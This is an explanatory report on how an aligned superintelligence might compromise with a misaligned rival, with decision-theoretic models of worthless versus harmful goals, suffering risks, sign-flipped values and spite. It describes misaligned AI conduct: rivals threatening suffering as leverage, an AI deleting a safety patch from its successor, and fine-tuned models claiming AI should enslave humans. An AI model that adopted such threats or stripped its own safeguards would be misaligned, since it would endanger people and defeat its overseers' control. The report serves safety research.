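# Worthless and Actively Harmful Goals in Compromise with a Misaligned Superintelligence

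## The two kinds of rival and the zero point between them

Compromise with a misaligned superintelligence is a problem in AI safety and moral philosophy. A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking and planning, and a misaligned one pursues goals that conflict with human values. No such system exists yet. The problem arises if there are one day two superintelligences, one acting for human values and one not, and neither can easily defeat the other. They could fight over the matter and energy within their reach, or they could divide it. In this report, the aligned side is the superintelligence that acts for human values, together with the people it acts for, and the rival is the other superintelligence. What the aligned side should accept may depend on whether the rival would use its share for something pointless or something terrible.

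The argument for dividing is that both rivals could lose by fighting. In a passage by Scott Alexander, reproduced in LessWrong's *Values handshakes*, humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks. If the two fight when they meet, each risks losing everything and uses resources on weapons that could have gone toward its goal. Even the winner may be left too weak to resist a third party, and the loser might do something desperate, such as collapsing the vacuum and destroying the universe. Both might also be able to predict who would win, which would make the war redundant. They could instead split the territory, or merge into a single successor that pursues both goals in proportion to their strength, for example 60-40 if the odds of victory were 60 to 40.

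This reasoning doesn't depend on what paperclips or thumbtacks are worth. If we replace the thumbtacks with human flourishing, the odds of victory stay the same, but one party now has a moral opinion about what the other does with its share.

### A game without sympathy

The paperclip maximizer is the stock example of a misaligned AI. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer* defines it as an agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips, counting both their number and how long each one lasts. "Paperclip" means any arrangement of matter that humans would find worthless even from a very cosmopolitan point of view, so the example covers a great many goals besides making actual paperclips.

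Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, used the paperclip maximizer in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) to repair the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the ordinary version, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each scores 3. If both defect, each scores 2. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way get 2 each instead of 3.

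In the usual prisoner's dilemma, two criminals each face a year in prison and can testify against one another. Testifying takes a year off one's own sentence and adds two to the other's. Yudkowsky objected that students have to pretend not to care about the other criminal, which people can't really do. Somebody who would feel bad about the other's three years in prison doesn't have the payoffs in the table. A humane player really has those payoffs only if the opponent's gains don't matter to that player.

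So he supposed that four billion people have a fatal disease that only "substance S" can cure. Humans can produce S only by working with a paperclip maximizer from another dimension, which wants S to make paperclips. It cares only about paperclips in its own universe, so humans can't bargain with it by offering to make paperclips or threatening to destroy them. The two sides have not met before and will not meet again. Each gets one chance to seize extra S, but doing so destroys some of it.

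| | Humans cooperate | Humans defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip maximizer cooperates** | 2 billion lives saved, 2 paperclips | 3 billion lives saved, 0 paperclips |
| **Paperclip maximizer defects** | 0 lives saved, 3 paperclips | 1 billion lives saved, 1 paperclip |

Yudkowsky wrote that he picked the numbers to provoke indignation. He also stipulated that the paperclip maximizer feels no pleasure at gaining paperclips and no hurt if humans betray it. Both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, even though a billion lives seem to far outweigh two paperclips and defecting looks like the decent thing to do. If humans act on their indignation and the maximizer also defects, a billion people die whom mutual cooperation would have saved.

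The post considers only paperclips, but its table can be extended to a rival with actively harmful goals. Suppose humans consider each unit the rival gains as bad as the loss of *c* billion lives. The human score for a cell is then the lives saved, in billions, minus *c* times the rival's units. Mutual cooperation scores 2 − 2*c* and mutual defection scores 1 − *c*. While *c* is below 1, mutual cooperation scores higher and the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. At exactly 1, both cells score zero. Above 1, humans prefer mutual defection, which wastes some of the substance, because less of it then reaches the rival. The rival's own preferences don't change with *c*.

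### The test against an empty region

A rival's goals are worthless if humans should be indifferent between a region of space, such as a planet or a galaxy, in the rival's hands and the same region left empty. The goals are disvaluable if the region would be worse than an empty one. A rival might also make something mildly good, which is a less serious problem. Making paperclips is the standard example of a worthless goal. Disvaluable goals would include creating suffering, or distorted versions of things that humans care about. An AI might come to have such goals through a near miss, where its goals come close to human values but differ in some terrible way, or because someone's error reversed the sign of the values it was meant to serve.

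Yudkowsky, in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, draws nearly the same line. He calls a risk hyperexistential if the AI's outcome would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. An ordinary existential catastrophe is no worse than that. The two lines differ in some cases because his benchmark includes everyone's death and applies to the outcome as a whole. A rival that spared humanity but set aside one distant planet for torture might well do better than his benchmark, even though that planet would be worse than an empty one. The regional test is more useful for a bargain over territory, since the parties are negotiating over regions. The EA Forum's *Hellish existential catastrophe* includes the zero point in its definition, which requires that a catastrophe both destroy humanity's long-term potential and create negative value on an astronomical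 scale.

### Why the line needs a zero

Utilities in decision theory have no natural zero, so we can't simply define a disvaluable rival as one whose results have negative utility. Utilities represent preferences, including preferences between gambles, and adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change any choice.

Suppose the aligned side rates its own use of a region at 1, an empty region at 0 and the rival's use at −0.5. It then prefers an even gamble between its own use and the rival's, which has an expected value of 0.25, to a guarantee that the region stays empty. Multiplying every rating by four and adding ten gives 14, 10 and 8. The gamble is now worth 11, so the aligned side still prefers it to the empty region. None of the ratings is negative any more, but the rival's use still ranks below emptiness, and the drop from empty to rival is still half the rise from empty to aligned.

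The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the simplest form of the game using only the order of each player's payoffs. A player's preference table therefore can't show whether the player considers the opponent's winnings neutral or bad. Finding that out requires a comparison with something outside the game.

The zero point is an empty region because emptiness doesn't depend on how strong the rival is. Bargaining theory usually measures from what each party would get if talks failed. That baseline is useful for predicting which deals the parties will accept, but it is wrong for separating worthless goals from harmful ones, since a galaxy of torment could count as a gain if war would have produced two.

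*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses a similar method to put a number on the value of a future. It counts a eutopia, meaning a near-best future, as more than twice as good as another future if an even gamble between eutopia and near-term extinction is better than having the other future for certain. Extinction is therefore the zero point. The same method can measure values below zero, by finding the gamble between the aligned side using a region and the rival using it that is exactly as good as the region being empty for certain. If the aligned side needs a one-in-three chance of using the region to break even, the rival's use is half as bad as the aligned side's use is good. If the rival's use is merely worthless, any chance of the aligned side using the region makes the gamble better than emptiness. The ratio between the two values stays the same under any rescaling, and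 it later determines how much the aligned side loses by ceding a share.

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) counts both human extinction and takeover by a misaligned AI as roughly zero-value futures, and mentions net-negative futures separately. This is a reasonable shorthand, but it assumes that the AI's goals are worthless rather than actively harmful.

### Is the worthless rival really at zero?

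People disagree about whether a paperclip maximizer is better than nothing. In *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, a thought experiment for an online forum, everything alive dies in either case and the only choice is whether a paperclip maximizer survives. Some commenters chose the paperclipper, including one who saw it as a sort of memorial to humanity, since paperclips are a human invention. Another thought it might do tolerably well on several theories of welfare, because it can satisfy its desires, learn and achieve things, and concluded that its existence was better than nothing, though far short of the best use of the same resources. Others chose nothing, because the paperclipper might run simulations with suffering minds in them or stop new life from arising. They also argued that it might want paperclips in places it can never reach, and if thwarted desires count as bad, its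 life could be bad overall.

The worry about new life concerns what an empty region might turn into, and the worry about simulations concerns what the AI does while making paperclips, so neither is about the value of the paperclips themselves. To avoid the first worry, one commenter proposed comparing a paperclipper with a permanently sterile universe. The remaining disagreement is over whether the AI's own satisfaction has any value. If it does, a paperclip region could be better than nothing, but probably only slightly, since the AI would turn nearly all its matter into paperclips and keep little for the mind that enjoys them. Treating the worthless rival as exactly zero therefore seems a fair simplification, provided that the AI doesn't keep suffering minds as part of its machinery.

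The value of an empty cosmos is disputed too. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that on certain environmentalist or suffering-focused views, widespread settlement of other star systems might be a moral catastrophe, and the best outcome might be to keep most of the reachable cosmos as a permanent nature preserve. Someone who prizes untouched space would rate a galaxy of paperclips below an empty one, and so would class the paperclip maximizer as disvaluable. Someone who cares only about suffering would rate the two galaxies equally, and might worry more about the aligned side's own colonies. How a rival is classed "by human lights" therefore depends on which humans' values are used.

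The test also assumes that the value of a region doesn't depend on what happens elsewhere. Some views in population ethics, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call variable-value views, rate a population by a combination of its total and average wellbeing. On these views, a region of modestly happy beings might be good in an otherwise empty universe but bad in one where everyone else is extremely happy. Paperclips don't raise this problem because they have no wellbeing to average.

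### What the rival wants and what it does to get it

A paperclip maximizer can do enormous wrong in pursuit of a neutral goal because, as Arbital puts it, "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". If the AI kills eight billion people for their atoms, the killing is a crime against each of them, but the paperclips it makes afterwards are still no worse than empty space.

In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two worries that are often conflated. One is that misaligned AIs will kill everyone, take their property and overthrow their governments. The other is that the AIs will steer the future by their own values and leave it roughly worthless. To isolate the second, he imagines a human sect that arose in the 1960s, whose members are law-abiding, kind and cooperative and like to spend their money on paperclips. On ordinary liberal principles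 this is their own business, like stamp collecting. Carlsmith then lets the sect grow, by entirely honest means, until most of the future's resources go to paperclips while everyone else lives securely on plots that are ample by today's standards. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but very different from murder and theft, and more like losing a race to settle uninhabited land.

Carlsmith's tolerance doesn't extend to people who torture others in their own backyard, or who abuse digital minds there once personal computers can run them. He describes the goals that humans needn't indulge as "actively evil rather than merely meaningless". A sadist who never steals or invades still violates the rights of his victims at home.

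A rival's methods matter most before a treaty, and its goals matter most afterward. An enforceable treaty can forbid the rival to kill, steal or invade, but what happens inside the territory ceded to it still depends on what it wants, unless the aligned side offers it something in exchange for making something else. Before a treaty, even a rival with a harmless goal can be dangerous, because it can make threats. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Alice doesn't care about animals but threatens to mistreat great numbers of them because Bob does care. A paperclip maximizer has no desire for suffering, but it could likewise threaten to create it because the aligned side would make concessions to prevent it.

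The contrast between the two kinds of goal suggests that ceding resources to a worthless rival is waste, while ceding them to a disvaluable rival is complicity, or knowingly contributing to someone else's wrong. A galaxy given over to paperclips is wasted compared with what the aligned side would have built there. A galaxy given over to suffering loses that value too, but the charge of complicity rests on what the rival puts there, which is worse than nothing and, if there are victims, wrongs them. Judging a concession in either way omits the war that could follow a refusal. If the aligned side refuses, the galaxy may stay empty or fill with people living good lives, but the rival may also take it by force, along with several others.

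## How a rival's goals come to produce disvalue

A galaxy of paperclips is worse than an empty one if anything in it suffers, and whether anything does depends on how the rival works as well as on what it makes. A rival with a neutral goal could create suffering as a by-product. One whose goals resemble human values could fill its territory with a distorted version of what humans care about. Or the rival might want the harm itself, because an error has reversed its values or because it is spiteful. These cases differ in how easily the harm could be separated from the goal. A paperclip maximizer would give up a painful method for a painless one that worked equally well, but a rival that wants suffering would not, because the painless method would defeat its goal.

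### Suffering as a by-product

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines a suffering risk as a risk of severe suffering that would vastly exceed all the suffering there has been on Earth. An AI could cause suffering on this scale even if it were indifferent to suffering.

A superintelligence turning a galaxy into paperclips would need workers, whether robots or programs. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do so. If so, the superintelligence might build workers that feel pain because such workers would be the most efficient. Sotala and Gloor call these workers suffering subroutines. They add that humans evolved empathy for reasons that may not apply to a superintelligence with no equals to get along with. In a compromise, the rival does have an equal, the aligned side, which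 cares about the workers and may be able to bargain over how the rival treats them.

The workers' lives might contain little pleasure to offset the pain. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson hypothesized that negative emotions prompt specific responses, as fear prompts escape, while positive emotions encourage open-ended activities, such as play, that build skills and friendships. An AI that wanted obedient workers would have much more use for fear than for joy.

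Suffering could also come from the rival's research. Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for cases such as an AI simulating people in enough detail that the simulations are conscious, studying their psychology in various situations, and then destroying them. An AI might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate whether it will meet other civilizations, and so repeat the suffering of wild animals. A paperclip maximizer negotiating with the aligned side would have an obvious reason to study humans. In an essay on near misses at Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik points out that such a maximizer would have no intrinsic reluctance to simulate people and animals in unbearable pain if that was useful.

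How far this would push the value of a paperclip region below zero depends on proportions. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate by Bostrom that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If the rival used a billionth of that capacity for miserable minds, there would be 10¹⁶ of them, more than a million times the number of people alive today. But the aligned side could have filled the same star with 10²⁵ happy minds, so if a miserable life is as bad as a happy one is good, the rival's use of the star is only a billionth as bad as the aligned side's use would be good. On that assumption, the rival's use can be treated as worthless for almost any practical purpose. Some people, though, believe that no amount of happiness can counterbalance torture, an intuition that Sotala and Gloor find in several moral traditions. If the 10¹⁶ minds were being tortured, these people could hardly treat the harm as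 negligible.

Nobody knows how simple a program can be and still suffer. If very simple ones can, an indifferent AI might create enormous amounts of suffering without noticing. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, most of the rival's machinery may feel nothing. It may also be possible to motivate a mind without pain. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds that run on "gradients of bliss", responding to differences in pleasure. If such minds worked as well as the suffering kind, a paperclip maximizer would lose nothing by using them, and the aligned side might persuade it to switch by offering little in return.

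An AI doesn't have to be misaligned to produce suffering as a by-product. Bostrom has estimated that 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling space. A utilitarian superintelligence that took this figure literally might send out colonizing robots that suffer, if designing ones that don't would take longer.

### Distorted human values

In a scenario that Tomasik calls MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible. The AI tries to do so, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and it fills the cosmos with minds that have severe mental illnesses, including depression, anxiety and schizophrenia. Their suffering is far less intense than it would be if the AI were optimizing for suffering.

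A paperclip maximizer can't make this mistake, because a defective paperclip can't suffer. An AI fills galaxies with minds only if its goals involve minds, and it gets those goals from people who were trying to teach it what they care about. The creatures it makes are also likely to resemble the ones humans sympathize with, which is why Reducing Suffering suggests that many near misses would produce more suffering than paperclip maximizers would. In the example of the star, miserable minds took up a billionth of the rival's capacity, but this AI's goal is to make minds, so they could take up nearly all of it.

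Better values can even make the outcome worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so an AI might be able to simulate roughly 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. Many animal advocates value a cow at more than 1/28 of a human. An AI they taught to agree could get more value out of its resources by simulating cows. If those cows were disturbed, there would be more suffering by the advocates' own standards than if the AI had cared only about people.

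This doesn't explain why a slightly wrong mind should be miserable instead of just slightly less happy. Sotala and Gloor offer a possible reason, the Anna Karenina principle, named after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. If many things have to go right for a mind to do well, one error can spoil it. They also cite psychological research that bad experiences affect people more strongly than good ones, and that people adapt more fully to good changes than to bad ones. They make these points about undirected technological progress, but the points apply at least as well to an AI that builds minds from a faulty plan. But they also describe a study in which people living in slums reported more satisfaction with their lives than outsiders might expect, so minds can apparently do tolerably well with a good deal wrong.

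Some near misses might be mildly good, and others mostly empty. Tomasik notes that many near-miss AIs might misunderstand what makes a creature sentient and so create much less sentience than an aligned AI would. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might also understand human values well enough to avoid the worst agonies, such as physical torture, which a paperclip maximizer wouldn't try to avoid. Tomasik has no firm view on which kind of AI would cause more suffering overall.

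Distortion can also come from values that people actually held. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought it might cause "lascivious" dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. An AI that learned human values partly from history might give such ideas too much weight. It might also pick up the human taste for cruelty, as in Roman gladiator fights or the wish to see criminals suffer. Suffering would then be part of the AI's goal, because the people it learned from approved of it.

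Observing people more closely may not fix the problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an AI that tries to infer what people want from their behaviour. People plan imperfectly, so any behaviour could reflect either their preferences or their mistakes. Someone who turns down a promotion may prefer free time to money, or may want the money but be too afraid to take the job. In principle, someone who wants to be happy and plans fairly well could behave exactly like someone who wants to be miserable and consistently plans badly. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone can't determine which interpretation is right, and that favouring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out interpretations that would serve the person very badly. The AI also needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which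 it can't get from observation alone.

### Reversed values

In Tomasik's other scenario, SignFlip, an AI has a perfect description of human values, a function V that scores how good every possible outcome is. People tell the AI to maximize V, but a cosmic ray strikes its memory and puts a minus sign in front of V. The AI now maximizes −V, so it makes the score as low as it can. It fills every galaxy it can reach with torment, and by definition no outcome could be worse by human values.

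The more accurately humans have specified their values, the worse this gets, because the specification gives the AI the information it needs to make people miserable. If someone has persuaded humanity to care about insects, the AI will torment insects as well.

Tomasik describes SignFlip as a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would handle errors caused by cosmic rays, and independent teams could check each other's specifications for mistakes. But he also gives a real case in which a small error reversed an instruction. In 2016 hackers sent a fake Google security warning to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff whether it was real, and Charles Delavan replied that the email was legitimate and that Podesta should change his password immediately. Delavan later said he had meant to type "illegitimate",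 an error that did more harm than a gibberish reply would have.

The harm from a sign flip depends heavily on the AI's original goal. Flipping a paperclip maximizer produces a paperclip minimizer, which hardly makes any difference, since almost any future would contain few paperclips anyway. Flipping an AI designed to prevent suffering could do far more harm. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. Even a perfect suffering-minimizer can remove only that millionth, while the flipped version would create all the rest. On this simple calculation, giving an AI the goal does more harm than good if the chance of a flip exceeds one in a million. Tomasik doesn't treat this as settled, and thinks concern about suffering is probably still worth spreading among people who research these questions.

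He also observes, half-jokingly, that this is an argument for an AI that values happiness and ignores suffering. If its goal were reversed, it would aim for a universe without happiness, and an empty universe would meet that goal. Without the reversal, the AI would still be liable to MisconfiguredMinds, because it would try to create happy creatures. An AI that cared only about preventing suffering would avoid that problem because it wouldn't try to create them, but it would be catastrophic if its goal were reversed.

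### Yudkowsky's patch

Yudkowsky thinks of possible AIs as points in a design space, where two designs are close if a small change turns one into the other. An AI that optimizes V is very close to one that optimizes −V. He argues that designers should keep any AI they build far from designs that would produce fates worse than death, even if they are confident they can prevent errors.

He doesn't ask designers to keep an AI equally far from ordinary catastrophes, because he thinks that is impossible. An AI powerful enough to save the world must be close in design to one that destroys it, just as a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is close to one that gives −34. Designers can only prevent the errors. But most simple goals would merely lead an AI to kill everyone, and it would create something worse than death only if something in its design singled out that outcome. Because such outcomes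 are so bad and so few designs lead to them, he thinks it is possible and worthwhile to stay well away from them.

Suppose designers want an AI that optimizes V anyway. Yudkowsky considers the apparent fix of giving it the goal U = V + W instead. Under W, the worst possible outcome is a piece of paper with a particular meaningless string written on it. Nobody would write the string by accident, so W makes no practical difference while the AI works properly.

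Suppose the worst use of a unit of resources scores −1 on V, and turning the same unit into pieces of paper with the string scores −100 on W. If a sign flip makes the AI maximize −V − W, it gains 1 from a unit spent on torment and 100 from a unit spent on paper, so it covers the universe with paper. A region full of paper is no worse than an empty one, so the patch has turned a disvaluable rival into a worthless one. The paper would also serve as a decoy for extortionists, who could threaten to make it instead of threatening to hurt people.

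The arithmetic works only if the penalty keeps growing with the number of pieces of paper. Otherwise the reversed AI could write the string once and spend its remaining resources on torment. The error also has to reverse the whole of U. If it reverses V before W is added, the AI maximizes −V + W, and will torment people and avoid writing the string.

Yudkowsky's own objection is that a properly working AI would remove W when it built its successor. It would regard the paper as the worst thing that could happen, and it would notice that nobody would ever make the paper unless an AI had W among its goals, whether by malfunctioning or by inviting a threat. Removing W would be the easiest way to prevent the disaster. An AI that cared only about V might want W as insurance, but once W is one of its goals, it has a reason to get rid of it. The successor would be back to V alone, so a sign error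 would make it pursue −V.

Yudkowsky suggests choosing a different kind of event for W, one that humans don't care about but that would happen at least once in the history of the universe without any AI's help. Deleting W would no longer prevent the event, so the AI would have a reason to keep W. But if the AI cared about the event too much, it would neglect V to prevent it, and if it cared too little, the event might not distract a reversed AI from torment. Yudkowsky says the AI should spend only a small effort on prevention, but he doesn't say what weight would keep the effort small and still distract a reversed AI.

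In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann takes the objection less seriously than Yudkowsky does. The AI could commit to keeping its modified goals, for example by caring about keeping them for its own sake. Baumann admits that it isn't clear how to build in such a commitment, and that making it impossible for the AI to change its goals might also block changes that turn out to be desirable. He also reports a cleverer answer from Stuart Armstrong, which is to score one excellent outcome at 1, a different one at −1 and everything else at 0. Under certain assumptions about what the AI can bring about, it will produce something excellent whether it maximizes or minimizes the score. But the two excellent outcomes are hard to describe. If we could describe them reliably, we would have solved much of the original problem, and a slight mistake in either description could produce MisconfiguredMinds.

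Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea, deflecting threats, in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They tried to get language models to treat a threat to burn money exactly as they would treat a threat to harm the person they were acting for. If a threatener accepts the substitute and the agent refuses to give in, the threatener burns its own money and the person comes to no harm. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and compared the agent's responses. Simply instructing the model to adopt the new goal worked much worse than training it further on examples or splitting the task into steps. In the stepwise method, the model checked for a threat to burn money, rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and responded to the rewritten version in a fresh context. This method also had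 the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

A decoy can work without disturbing much else, which is encouraging, but the stepwise method wouldn't help with SignFlip. The surrounding program makes the substitution, so the model itself doesn't come to care about burned money. Yudkowsky's patch requires the AI to actually have the harmless aversion among its goals, because otherwise an error would have nothing harmless to reverse.

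Yudkowsky's preferred solution is to keep the dangerous information out of early AIs. An early AI would carry out limited tasks, affect the world only in ways its operators had approved, and never contain a full description of human values, especially not of the things people consider worse than death. If its goals were then reversed, it would not pursue anything worse than paperclips. Learning human values in general is therefore a bad goal for an early AI, because an AI told to find out everything people value would have what it needs to find out everything they dread. He thinks it might be safer for the AI to learn from examples that people have labelled, provided they put the same "bad" label on death and on everything worse.

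When two superintelligences compete, the aligned one presumably represents human values in full, which is the kind of design Yudkowsky would have early developers avoid. Its rival will probably also know what humans dread, if it has studied them. Separation can keep a reversed goal from aiming at torment, but a superintelligence could still learn what torment is.

### Spite

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if, at least in some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. It might target everybody, only a particular group, or only agents that it believes have wronged it. An AI can be spiteful without having a description of human values among its goals, because it can find out what others want and work against that. Spite isn't quite the same as sadism, since a sadist wants others to suffer, while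 a spiteful agent might be satisfied with ruining a plan whose owner never finds out.

Training could produce spite in several ways. If developers put many AIs in competition and keep the one with the highest score relative to the others, an AI can do as well by lowering the others' scores as by raising its own. A reputation for spite can also be useful, because opponents will give way to an agent they expect to fight no matter how much it loses. And an AI that learns from human behaviour will see many examples of people retaliating when it doesn't benefit them.

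Macé and colleagues also think that spite could arise because an AI overgeneralizes from its training. They give the example of AIs that learn to cooperate because each would punish any betrayal forever. The threat prevents betrayal, so the punishment never happens in training and the AIs never learn that it is excessive. It may also be simpler for an AI to learn to enjoy punishing than to calculate when punishment is worthwhile. Something like this may have happened to humans. Deterrence probably explains why people evolved to be vengeful, but a review that Macé and colleagues cite found that people don't seem to be thinking about deterrence when they take revenge, and sometimes do so in ways that make no sense as deterrence. Vengefulness is also much more common in people than an unconditional wish to do others great harm.

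Training also had unexpectedly broad effects in a well-known experiment that wasn't specifically about spite. Jan Betley and colleagues, whose work appears in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* list, trained language models to write insecure computer code without warning the user. Some of the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and claimed that AI should enslave humans. They did this inconsistently, and a chatbot's claim about enslaving humans is weak evidence of any lasting desire. But the experiment shows that developers can produce hostile behaviour unintentionally.

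The Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent astronomical suffering caused by AI, now studies how traits such as spitefulness and sadism emerge in language models, including when no conflict provokes them. In its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, the Center says it would prefer misaligned AIs to be indifferent to humans rather than malicious. Macé and colleagues hope that developers could influence which of these an AI becomes even if they fail to align it, because AIs will tend to preserve whatever preferences they have. They suggest scoring AIs on their own performance instead of their rank, and removing spiteful examples from the training data, but they aren't confident that either will work.

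A spiteful rival would be harder to bargain with even before it had any territory. It would mind the destruction of war less because the other side also loses, and gain more from victory because the other side ends up with less. What it would do with its territory afterward depends on the kind of spite. A generally spiteful rival could use its share to make whatever the aligned side would hate most. A vengeful one might make paperclips peacefully until it decided that the aligned side had wronged it, perhaps during the conflict that led to the treaty. By contrast, a rival that makes bad things only as leverage would do so only if the aligned side refused its demands.

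## What each ceded share costs

Even a rival that makes terrible things may be worth bargaining with if fighting it would end worse. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two ideologies racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values on everything within reach. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if it means eliminating most wild habitats. Each side has an even chance of winning and rates its own victory at 100 and the other's at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

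The welfarists could propose a deal instead. They would get rid of 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the ones the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the big animals don't depend on. They would keep some of everything for diversity, and add robot animals and simulations that don't suffer. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists might find this about 60% as good as winning. Both sides would then get 60 for certain instead of 50 on average.

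The ecologists' goal is harmful by the welfarists' standards, but the scores don't show this because an ecologist victory is scored 0 as the worst result in the example. Welfarists who would accept the loss of most wild habitats presumably prefer a planet without wildlife to one full of painful deaths. The deal still works because the welfarists can give the ecologists most of what they want without leaving most of the suffering in place.

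Many rivals would offer less room for compromise. Tomasik also considers a paperclip maximizer that is twice as powerful as a staple maximizer. They could split everything two to one, but if both are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average result of a gamble, they would be just as happy to fight at two-to-one odds. To gain from a compromise, they would need something else to trade. Perhaps the staples could be designed with room for a paperclip inside. Or the two sides might need different raw materials. For example, paperclip makers want planets with iron and carbon, while people who want to run happy simulations need stars for energy, so they could swap.

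Forethought expects little gain from trade between views on which twice the resources are twice as good, because each view's best use of resources is likely to be very specific. Two views can also be too similar to trade. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, no single act of worship will satisfy both, and either might do better trading with Claudia, who cares about the environment. By the same reasoning, a near-miss AI that wants to fill galaxies with minds could be a worse trading partner than a paperclip maximizer, since it would want the same stars as the aligned side.

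### What war wastes

Two sides with nothing to trade can still both gain by not fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why rational states ever go to war when both know beforehand that they will lose something by fighting. Whatever settlement the war produces, both would have been better off agreeing to it without the war. Powell (2006) calls this the inefficiency puzzle.

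Fearon gives the example of two people who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can instead go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each of them. Neither should accept less than that, but both do better than fighting with any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. More generally, suppose state A wins with probability *p* and war costs the two states the equivalent of shares *a* and *b* of what they are fighting over. Both then prefer to war any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*, which is called the bargaining range. This range always exists if both costs are positive. Fearon's exception is a state that enjoys fighting for its own sake.

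Neither person in the example minds what the other buys with the money. If one of them planned to spend it on torture, the other might be glad to see some of it destroyed.

### Adding a harmful rival

The following model extends Fearon's argument as an illustration, and neither Fearon nor Tomasik proposed it. The aligned side and the rival contest a stock of resources of size 1. To the aligned side, a unit is worth 1 in its own hands, 0 if it is empty and −*d* in the rival's hands. The disvalue rate *d* is 0 for a worthless rival and positive for a harmful one. Under a deal, the aligned side keeps a share *s* and the rival gets the rest, so the aligned side values the deal at

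*s* − *d*(1 − *s*).

In a war, the aligned side wins with probability *p*. The fighting destroys a fraction *c* of the resources, which then count as empty, and the winner takes what is left. The aligned side values the war at

(1 − *c*)(*p* − *d*(1 − *p*)).

The deal is at least as good as the war if

*s* ≥ (1 − *c*)*p* + *cd*/(1 + *d*).

On the right, (1 − *c*)*p* is what the aligned side can expect to hold after a war. The other term is the extra share it should demand because the rival is harmful. That extra is zero when *d* is 0 and approaches *c* as *d* grows. With even odds and a war that destroys a fifth of everything, the results are:

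| Disvalue rate *d* | Value of war to the aligned side | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 9 | −3.2 | 0.58 |

After such a war, the aligned side can expect to hold 0.4, the rival 0.4, and nobody the remaining 0.2. Suppose a deal instead gives the aligned side 0.4 and the rival 0.6. If the rival is worthless, this is as good as war, because it doesn't matter whether the rival or nobody holds the extra 0.2. If *d* is 9, the extra 0.2 does 1.8 of harm. Each unit that moves from the rival to the aligned side is worth 10, since it prevents 9 of harm and creates 1 of good. The aligned side therefore needs another 0.18 to make up for the harm, for a total of 0.58.

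The destruction caused by war is a pure loss if the rival's goals are worthless, but partly a gain if they are harmful, because the rival has less to pursue them with. For the same reason, humans in the extended version of Yudkowsky's game preferred mutual defection once they considered the rival's gains bad enough.

In Fearon's version, a state always accepts a share a bit below its odds of winning, since settling saves the cost of the war. But an aligned side with an even chance of winning won't accept a share below 0.58. It would rather fight, which is worth −3.2, than flip a coin for everything, which is worth −4. The aligned side demands more than its odds of winning whenever *d*/(1 + *d*) is greater than *p*.

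A more destructive war can strengthen the aligned side's bargaining position. If the war would destroy nine-tenths of everything, the smallest acceptable share at *d* = 9 rises from 0.58 to 0.86. The rival, if it cares only about its own holdings, would concede a share of up to 0.95 to avoid such a war. But the model treats whatever the war destroys as empty. A war on that scale would presumably kill nearly everyone the aligned side acts for, and if their deaths count as a further loss, the aligned side should accept a smaller share.

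### What the rival will concede

A paperclip maximizer doesn't mind if the aligned side's galaxies are full of happy people. It accepts any deal that leaves it with as much as it would expect to hold after a war, so the aligned side can keep up to (1 − *c*)*p* + *c*. With even odds and a war that destroys a fifth of the resources, that is 0.60. The bargaining range runs from 0.40 to 0.60 if what the rival makes is worthless. If the rival is equally indifferent but makes something harmful, the range shrinks to between 0.50 and 0.60 at *d* = 1 and between 0.58 and 0.60 at *d* = 9.

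A spiteful rival, or one with reversed values, would also count the aligned side's goods as bad. Let *e* be the rate at which it does so, so that a unit in the aligned side's hands is worth −*e* to a rival that values its own units at 1. The most it will let the aligned side keep is then (1 − *c*)*p* + *c*/(1 + *e*), and the width of the bargaining range is

*c*(1 − *de*)/((1 + *d*)(1 + *e*)).

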